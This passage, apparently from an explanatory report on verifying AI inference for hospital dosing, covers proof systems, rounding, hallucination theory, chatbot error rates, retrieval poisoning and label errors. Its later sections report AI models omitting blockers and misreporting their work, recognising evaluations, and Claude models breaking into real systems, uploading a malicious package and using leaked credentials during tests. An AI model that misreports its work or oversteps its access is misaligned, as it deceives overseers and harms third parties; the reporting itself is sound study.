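| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 249–341 times | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (about 17 billion active per token) | 72–94 times | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B and two Qwen3 models | 41–50 times | No |

The zkLLM figures come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), and the Sable figures come from *Sable* (2026), by the system's developer, Solberg. Each system has a different baseline, so the table gives only a rough ranking.

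A 72-fold overhead rules out proving every reply for a popular chatbot, but it could be manageable for a hospital group that sends 10,000 notes a day. If each request came to 1,024 tokens, one H100 would take about 26 hours to prove a day's requests, so two would be enough. The delay might matter more than the cost, because FlashProve reaches this speed by proving 24 requests together, and each batch takes nearly four minutes.

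FlashProve isn't ready for that job. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, and many patient records are longer. Solberg notes that a proof covers only one generated token by default. An optional setting covers every token in a reply, but it applies a looser standard, and if someone cuts a reply short, the shortened version still passes. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

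The proof is also tied to the commitment, not to the model's name. If a provider commits to a bad model from the start, every proof will still pass. The hospital can protect itself by requiring proofs during its own trial, so that the error rate it measures is for the same committed model that produces later answers.

### Why rounding gets in the way

The random test on $W$, $X$ and $Y$ works only if the two sides are exactly equal. Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each step to a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of the steps can change the final result. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

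Chips order their calculations for speed, and the order can vary with how many other customers' requests they are processing at the time. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied, and every later word depends on that choice. So an honest provider could run the same model twice on the same note and get two different replies.

FlashProve and Sable both solve this by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result whatever the order of operations. But the converted model is slightly different. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version disagreed with the 16-bit model about the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at 6.8%, the chance of agreeing on 100 tokens in a row would be $0.932^{100}$, or less than one in a thousand, if the positions were independent.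 This helps explain why, as Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, none of 192 replies from the ordinary floating-point model matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position.

A customer who wants an exact proof therefore has to use the converted model, and should repeat any accuracy trial on it. The loss of accuracy may be small. Solberg found that the converted Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

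Song's FlashProve-Next, from November 2026, aims to prove the floating-point computation that providers actually run, while hiding the weights, the model's structure and any hidden instructions. The server answers as usual and records its intermediate numbers. Afterwards, a separate program commits to the record, picks blocks of the computation at random, and proves that each result is within the rounding error allowed for that step. Each block starts from the inputs the server recorded, so rounding errors don't build up from one block to the next.

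Random checks will probably miss a small amount of cheating. If half the computation is bad, each check has an even chance of missing it, and the chance that 105 checks all miss is $2^{-105}$. Even a provider that made $2^{64}$ attempts would have a negligible chance of passing. But Song sets the default threshold at half, so the system tolerates a provider that skips just under half the computation or replaces just under half the words. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of checking by about 6.6.

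FlashProve-Next is also still slow. On a very small model with 0.6 billion weights, proving took about 103 times as long as answering. Song suggests proving only 1% of replies, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of them. If a provider cheated on 1,000 of the hospital group's 10,000 daily notes, its chance of escaping detection that day would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. If it altered only one patient's dose, that chance would be 99%. Song still lists full proofs for closed models with 30 billion weights or more as an open problem.

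| Method | What the provider must do | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on text | Nothing | A trusted copy of the model and a few hundred requests |
| Fingerprints such as TOPLOC | Send a few kilobytes with each reply | The weights, the full prompt and a GPU |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Spend many times the normal computing time | The commitment and an ordinary processor |
| Hardware attestation | Run the model in an enclave | A list of approved hashes, and trust in the chipmaker |

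### Three bugs and no attacker

Answers can get worse without anyone cheating. In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs that overlapped in time.

From 5 August, a routing error at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to how the company spread traffic made the problem worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. An affected user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong servers.

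On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. As a result, the models occasionally produced tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English reply, or made obvious errors in code.

A model chooses each word from a list of candidates with probabilities. In late August, Anthropic rewrote the code for that step to fix an older rounding problem, in which two parts of the calculation used different precisions and could give different answers for which word was most likely. The rewrite removed a workaround that had been hiding a flaw in Google's compiler. The flaw made a fast method for finding the most likely words sometimes return completely wrong results. This happened only for certain models and batch sizes, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

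Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its account is detailed and embarrassing enough to be believable, but customers could not check it. From outside, a provider with these bugs looks much like one that sends 16% of its traffic to a cheaper model.

### Would attestation have caught the bugs?

Attestation would have caught the routing error only if the hash covered each server's settings and the customer's software rejected all but the standard kind of server. But both kinds were legitimate Anthropic servers, so an approved list would probably have included both.

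The misconfiguration would probably have changed the hash, if the hash covered that setting. But Anthropic made the change deliberately, without knowing it was faulty, so it would presumably have approved the new hash too.

Attestation would not have caught the compiler bug. Anthropic was running the code it meant to run, so the enclave would have signed the correct hash of a program that sometimes dropped the most probable word. Reproducible builds wouldn't have helped either, since anyone who compiled the same source with the same compiler would have reproduced the flaw.

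An exact proof could have caught the error, because it checks the answer against the model's mathematical definition rather than against the compiler's output. If the definition requires the most likely word to come next and the server returns another, no valid proof exists. FlashProve checks one token by default, so it would have caught the error only if that token was wrong. FlashProve-Next, at its default threshold, would have accepted an occasional wrong word.

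Anthropic's tests missed the problems too, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made examples of the failures harder to find. Confidential computing would have made finding them harder still. The compiler bug came and went depending on whether debugging tools were switched on, and an enclave doesn't allow such tools.

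Attestations might still have helped diagnose the problem. Anthropic had trouble connecting the complaints with its recent changes, and a customer who kept every hash would have had a record of when the software changed. That record might not have included the change on 29 August, when complaints spiked, because that change affected where requests went and not necessarily what any server was running.

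## Why does an untampered model still give wrong answers?

After Anthropic fixed the three bugs, customers again had the Claude models it had trained, but those models still make mistakes. Every language model gives some wrong answers, even when every chip, compiler and server works correctly. Many of the causes lie in how developers train and test models.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives high probability to a vast collection of text. More exactly, training tries to make this number small:

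$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[-\log \hat p(x)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to text $x$. A model scores well by matching the training text, and the formula has no term for whether that text is true. In post-training, the developer refines the model with more examples and feedback, often partly to reduce false statements.

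Language models learn style from text more easily than isolated facts, because rules of spelling and grammar recur in millions of sentences, while nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from text that doesn't state it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all in the requested format and all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

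### Why generating is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explain hallucination by comparing the task of generating a valid statement with the task of labeling a given statement valid or not. They call the second task Is-It-Valid, and its test is an equal mix of valid statements from the training text and random errors.

Any language model can do the labelling. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. The model labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Then

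$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is how often the model generates an error and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often it labels a statement wrongly. The fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

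If the last two terms are negligible and the model mislabels 10% of the mix, at least 20% of what it generates will be errors. A model can mislabel an error as valid only if it gives that error a probability above the threshold, so it will sometimes generate that error. It can also mislabel a valid statement by giving it too little probability. A calibrated model still puts about the right total probability on statements below the threshold, and valid statements there can account for only a little of it, so most of it goes to errors.

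Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower $\mathcal{L}$, so training would usually correct the imbalance. The bound doesn't depend on the model predicting one word at a time, and it holds even if the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many errors, which can raise the model's error rate further.

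### Facts that appear only once

The bound becomes more concrete for facts that follow no pattern. Suppose a tiny training set has ten statements of people's birthdays: five about Einstein, three about a famous singer, and one about each of two schoolteachers. Two of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, so the *singleton rate*, $\text{sr}$, is 2/10. Alan Turing showed that this rate estimates how often the next statement will be about somebody new, which here is about 20% of the time. A model that names a date for such a person has to guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

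For $N$ training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - s(N), \qquad s(N) = \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays, and $s(N)$ is a deduction for sample size. They summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect a base model (one that has had only pretraining) to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The formal guarantee is weaker for small training sets, as the next table shows for a perfectly calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20%.

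| Training examples | Deduction for sample size | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 percentage points | None |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

With 100 million examples, the bound is also nearly the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a hospital's drug doses. Pharmacology has patterns, so a model can work out some doses it has never seen. But the tablet strengths a company sells under each brand name are close to arbitrary. A dosing model will therefore probably do well on common drugs and worse on products its training text barely mentions.

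Other errors occur because the model is a poor fit for the task. In the 1980s, many language models predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time however much text it trains on. DeepSeek-V3 had similar trouble counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. It processes the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spells the word out and reliably gets 1. Better models can remove these errors, but better reasoning can't recover a person's birthday if the training text never mentioned it.

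### Why models keep guessing

A developer could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the industry's tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both are certain of the same 70 answers and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. One guesses all 30 and gets six right, while the other says "I don't know" to all 30.

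| Points lost for a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 70 |
| 1 | 52 | 70 |
| 3 | 4 | 70 |
| 9 | −140 | 70 |

The usual grading ranks the guesser higher, even though it gives 24 wrong answers and the other model gives none. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still favour a fair answer containing a hallucination over "I don't know".

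They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $c$ then expects to score

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $c > t$. The penalties are 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) They want this in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would carry little weight against dozens of tests that favour guessing.

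The incentive to guess is real, but the argument that it explains today's errors rests on this reasoning and the survey of ten benchmarks, not on an experiment in which a developer changed the grading and errors fell. Developers also decide how much to train for leaderboards. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which could have stopped favouring guesses in its own training even if no one else changed a benchmark.

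### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models don't have to hallucinate, though other researchers have claimed they always will. A program could answer only the questions covered by a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a model of text, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, but it would be less useful because it would answer very few questions. Earlier theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, found a related trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

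*Innovation* (2026), a later theory paper, points out that the 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds, defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating if it states something true that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 paper avoids part of this problem by letting $\mathcal{E}$ be any set of errors, but it assumes that all the training text is valid. Its bounds are minimums under that favourable assumption, so a hospital can't use them to work out how often its own model will be wrong, and someone has to measure that directly.

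### How often are current chatbots wrong?

Many of the measurements from 2026 concern elections, where researchers can check answers against official rules. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes an ongoing study for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that researches democracy. The researchers put real voters' questions to seven chatbot products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the actual ones.

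Error rates varied widely around the average. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit replied that it had also tested the website and found similar results.

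Other tests gave quite different rates:

| Who tested | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | Seven chatbots on US voting logistics | 13.9% of answers wrong or outdated |
| Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models | Eight models on US election questions | Almost 40% of answers had a factual error |
| Demos, a British think tank | Five AI services, 75 questions on Scotland's 2026 election | 34.1% of answers had a factual error |

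The Forum AI figure comes from AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, and the Demos figure from Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*. Demos found errors in 46.2% of ChatGPT's answers, more than four times the rate in the American study. The two studies used different questions, dates and scoring, and probably different versions of ChatGPT. If a scorer counts any mistake, a long answer with one wrong detail is an error. In the American study, 5.1% of answers across all topics had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear error or a misleading claim.

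NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on a different task, in which chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Chatbots' answers can also change within days. When the watchdog NewsGuard asked three AI tools about an unfounded allegation against a Texas Senate candidate, all three repeated it. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the allegation, AFP asked the tools again, and they cited the fact-checkers.

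These rates come from particular products answering particular questions in particular months. Voting rules vary by state and change between elections, so a chatbot has to find the current rule, often by searching the web, and can give a wrong answer because it relied on an old page. Drug doses are more stable but depend on the patient. The figures are therefore poor estimates of a dosing model's error rate, and it isn't obvious whether they are too high or too low. Kalai and colleagues also recommend combining errors and admissions of ignorance into one score. These figures don't do that, so a product that declined the hardest questions could look more accurate than one that tried them.

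They do show that widely used products make consequential mistakes, such as giving a wrong registration deadline, even when no one has tampered with the model.

### Leaving out what went wrong

Besides making false statements about the world, such as giving a wrong deadline, models that carry out tasks can mislead people about their own work. Suppose the hospital uses a model to review a patient's medicines, the file of kidney tests won't open, and the model recommends 50 mg without mentioning the file. Every statement in its report about the other records may be true, but the pharmacist would read the report differently if they knew the recommendation didn't take the kidney results into account.

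OpenAI found omissions of this type in the two models it released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

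No intruder had altered these models since OpenAI trained them. OpenAI could substantially reduce the omissions by adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, which also suggests that the omissions came from the models' behaviour, not from damaged files.

The problem has appeared in more than one release. In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done.

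Tests may also understate how often this happens. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being evaluated, and a model that behaves better during evaluation will score better than its normal behaviour merits. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground.

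### Real break-ins by intact models

An untampered model can also do something that nobody authorised. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and, in September, published an assessment of how the models had behaved.

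All four incidents happened during exercises in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access. An outside partner had built the exercises, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Four Claude models were involved, working alone for about 10 to 34 hours per run.

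In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real.

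In July, Anthropic largely accepted that reasoning and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It changed its view after rerunning the model from midway points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the preceding context were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

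The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to the misconfiguration and the models' own behaviour, and its evidence makes tampering with the weights a poor explanation. An intruder would have had to alter four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in use in January. Anthropic had also seen milder forms of the same behaviour before release. In a simulated copy of its exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. These results suggest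 that the models acquired the behaviour in training, though Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

Anthropic made this assessment itself, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate. The tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The incidents are therefore evidence of what these models can do under unusual conditions, but they don't measure how often a hospital's model would misbehave.

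### Protecting good and bad behaviour alike

A valid signature doesn't show that a model behaved well, just as it doesn't show that a dose is right. An enclave that protected Claude Mythos 5 would also preserve whatever led the model to upload the package, and the signature check would pass for every command it issued.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolation is a part of security that limits what a model can reach, whatever its weights contain. But it does little for the doctor who asks about a dose, because a wrong answer reaches the doctor through the system's normal output.

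Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work, and later widened the search to roughly 481 million. With confidential computing, such a search of customers' records could run only inside the enclave.

The developer can fix the behaviour only by changing something the protections guard, either by retraining the weights or by adding instructions, as OpenAI did in Codex. Customers whose software checks hashes of the weights and instructions then have to add the new version to their approved list and remove the old one.

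## What does "garbage in, garbage out" mean for a secured model?

A model that reasons perfectly can still give a wrong answer if someone gives it a wrong fact. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, 'Garbage In, Garbage Out'?* recounts that members of the British Parliament twice asked the inventor Charles Babbage whether his calculating machine would give right answers "if you put into the machine wrong figures". In his 1864 memoirs, Babbage wrote that he couldn't grasp the "confusion of ideas" behind the question.

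Babbage did describe something close to what they wanted. He said he could build a later machine, the Analytical Engine, to make the next calculation correctly even if someone moved its number wheels partway through. He thought the feature useless because the machine should be locked behind glass anyway. Neither the feature nor the lock would have corrected a figure that was wrong when it was entered.

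The earliest printed use of the phrase cited in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) is from The Hammond Times, an Indiana newspaper, on 10 November 1957. William Mellin, an army programmer, used it there to describe sloppy programming, not bad data. By October 1961, a Virginia newspaper was applying it to information fed into a computer. Two months later, a Los Angeles Times reader complained that data-processing staff used "Gigo" as an excuse, and argued that a proper system should include controls on its input.

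The history of the phrase also contains bad data. According to Atlas Obscura, an anonymous editor added an unsourced claim to Wikipedia in 2007 that an IBM instructor named George Fuechsel had coined it. A book repeated the claim three years later, and in 2011 someone cited the book on Wikipedia as the source. Fuechsel recalled coming up with the phrase in 1958 or 1959, which was after the Indiana article, and he had asked online whether he was really the first.

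### A wrong weight in the record

Suppose a drug's dose is 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight, and a clerk at the hospital records a 10 kg child's weight as 100 kg.

$$0.5 \times 10 = 5 \text{ mg} \qquad\qquad 0.5 \times 100 = 50 \text{ mg}$$

The encrypted note reaches the enclave exactly as the clerk typed it, the approved model applies the dosing rule correctly, and the reply comes back with a valid proof of inference. Every protection has worked, but the dose is ten times too high because the note already contained an error when it was encrypted.

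The model's output is correct given the note, but the note is wrong about the child. To trust the dose, the hospital also needs to know that the note matches the patient. The enclave can't confirm this because it has access only to the note.

Ordinary checks can catch some of these mistakes. No toddler weighs 100 kg, so the hospital's software could reject the number, or the model might flag it as inconsistent with the child's age. An adult's 154 pounds, entered as 154 kg, would get past a simple limit because some adults weigh that much. Comparing it with the weight from the last visit would probably catch the error.

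Sometimes the input lacks a fact altogether. MedCalc-Bench tests how well models work out medical risk scores from patient notes. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had AI agents recompute the scores, and the agents agreed on 887 of the 1,047 test cases. In 66 of those, they agreed that nobody could work out the score, because the note lacked something or the question didn't suit the patient. The original answer key gave an answer for all 66. One question, for example, asked for a correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. These are faults in a test, so they don't show how often real notes are incomplete. But a dosing system that must always return a number would also return one when the input didn't support it.

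### Guidance that has expired

Many systems search a library of documents for each question and add what they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This can supply information the model never learned, but any problem with the library can also affect the answer.

A document can become wrong without anyone changing it. Doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, and official guidance has since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies. They first asked models each question without any documents. They then added one genuine but outdated document and measured

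$$P = \frac{\text{correct answers that became wrong}}{\text{answers that were correct without the document}}$$

For GPT-5.5, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, so $P$ was about 89%. Among the open models, outdated documents overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's. These figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also told the models to follow the document. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so they used documents well but were bad at judging whether one still applied.

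The test always supplied an outdated document, so a real hospital's error rate would also depend on how often its search returned one. That could happen fairly often, because search tools usually rank documents by how closely their wording matches the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a policy changes from 30 days to 60, both versions match about equally well. The paper cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks versions and correctly answered 90% of questions about documents that change, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

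Ahmed and colleagues also found a fairly simple remedy. They showed models the same old document twice, changing only the date of the question, so that the advice was valid the first time and obsolete the second. Dates alone made little difference. When the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A hospital could store an expiry date with each guideline, but somebody would have to notice that the guideline had expired, since a signature on the old file would remain valid.

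### Mistakes in the answer key

Developers often train and test models on examples that each come with a label, which is meant to be the right answer. People or programs write the labels, and some are wrong.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked ten widely used test sets. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each label selected for checking. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the software flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images, and errors in the rest weren't counted. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators relabel all 50,000 using clearer definitions, and found about twice as many errors. The error rate is even higher in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?*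 (2026) estimates that more than a third of its labels are incorrect, so some of the images count as hard only because they are mislabeled.

| Test set | Counted by | Labels estimated to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ten common test sets, average | Northcutt and colleagues | At least 3.3% |
| ImageNet validation set | Northcutt and colleagues | At least 6% |
| ImageNet validation set | Volkov and colleagues | About 12% |
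| ImageNet-Hard | *Hard or Mislabeled?* | 36%, or 44% after a correction |
| MedCalc-Bench | Ye and colleagues | At least 27% |

Errors also spread when developers copy material from older tests without correcting it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced some wrong labels to mistakes copied from older tests, including a set of school maths problems.

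Wrong labels in a benchmark can make a good model look worse than it is. On MedCalc-Bench, the original labels understated leading models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. Training on wrong labels can also make the model itself worse. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 cases, using the original labels for one and recomputed labels for the other. They then tested both on 50 cases that doctors had worked out themselves. The copy trained on the original labels got 38.4% right, and the copy trained on the recomputed labels got 51.9%.

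The gap of 13.5 points is larger than a hospital should expect in general, because the researchers chose those 50 cases for having the most disagreement between the two sets of labels. Across 887 test cases the gap was 8.7 points, but that grading used the recomputed labels, which probably favoured the copy trained on labels of the same kind.

### Errors in the training text

Most of what a language model learns comes from ordinary text, which nobody has marked as right or wrong. In early 2025, Retraction Watch found nearly two dozen scientific articles that mentioned "vegetative electron microscopy" or a "vegetative electron microscope", neither of which exists. According to Gizmodo, the phrase may have originated when software read straight across the two columns of a 1959 paper.

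In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced "vegetative electron microscopy" to AI training data and called it a "digital fossil". Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* describes how scientists who used language models to help write their papers may have put the phrase back into the literature. Future developers may collect those papers as training text, much as a book became a source for Wikipedia's claim about Fuechsel. Deleting every document that contains the phrase would also remove the articles that explain the mistake, according to a version of the researchers' article at Information for Practice.

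Old medical advice is harder to find than a nonsense phrase because it looks like any other medical text. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Models did worse on newer guidelines, possibly because older ones have had more time to appear in the training text.

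### Tracing an answer back to its data

Mike Bursell (2025), in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, proposes using attestation to record which data a model learned from. Bursell heads the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation. The proposal has four steps:

1. The developer puts the data sets and the training program into an enclave, and the hardware signs a certificate containing their hashes.
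2. The developer embeds that certificate in the finished model.
3. The model runs in an enclave too, and the hardware signs a second certificate for it.
4. The user's software checks the second certificate and uses it to set up an encrypted connection.

With $D_1$ to $D_k$ as the data sets and $\theta$ as the weights that come out of training, the two certificates might look like this:

$$c_1 = \text{Sign}\big(H(D_1), \ldots, H(D_k),\, H(\text{training program}),\, H(\theta)\big)$$

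$$c_2 = \text{Sign}\big(H(\theta),\, c_1\big)$$

An answer that comes with $c_2$ leads back to $c_1$, and from there to every data set.

The chain also needs checks while the model is running. Most attestation systems measure an enclave when it starts, so they can miss a later fault, such as software that sends a request to the wrong one of two models in the same enclave. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks writes to memory during each request, then signs the input, the output and a record of whether any other operation interfered. With the monitor, requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for simple neural networks, both far smaller than a language model.

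Such a chain would mainly help with recalls, as batch numbers on medicines do. Suppose a supplier discovers that data set $D_3$ labelled children's weights in pounds as kilograms. Developers could search their certificates for $H(D_3)$, list the models trained on $D_3$ and warn the hospitals that used them. If a hospital had kept the certificate for each answer, it could find the patients whose doses came from those models.

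The records would also help people interpret test scores. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, reports concerns that suppliers may overtrain models on the test questions, and argues that dealing with this requires knowing exactly what data a model has seen.

A recall would still miss some models. If a developer had converted $D_3$ to another file format or merged it into a larger collection, the new file would have a different hash but the same wrong weights. Land and Bikel's inherited labels show how easily this happens. A recall could also cover too many answers, because every answer from a model traces back to all of its training data. If the model learned from 500 data sets and one was faulty, the certificates wouldn't show which answers the faulty one had affected.

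More importantly, somebody has to discover the fault first, and they can't do that by looking at the hash of $D_3$, which looks much like the hash of a corrected version. If the weights were already wrong when the developer computed the hash, the certificate accurately identifies those wrong weights.

### Authentic and false

Blockchain engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and check, and some blockchains run small programs called smart contracts. These programs can't observe the outside world, so they depend on an "oracle", a service that signs facts such as prices or rainfall and adds them to the record.

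Suppose a crop-insurance contract pays a farmer if less than 20 mm of rain falls in a month. Leaves have blocked the rain gauge, so it shows 0 mm after a wet month. The oracle signs that reading, and every computer on the network confirms that the signature is genuine. None of those computers can tell that it rained, so the contract pays out as written.

The hospital is in the same position when a clerk mistypes a weight and a secure system passes it on with a valid signature. Putting the scales online and having them sign their own readings would prevent typing errors, but not wrong readings from miscalibrated scales.

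Engineers reduce the oracle problem by combining several sources. If three rain gauges show 0, 41 and 43 mm, a contract that uses the middle value, 41 mm, doesn't pay. This works only if the sources fail independently. Three websites that all copy their figures from the blocked gauge would all show 0 mm.

### Does garbage in always mean garbage out?

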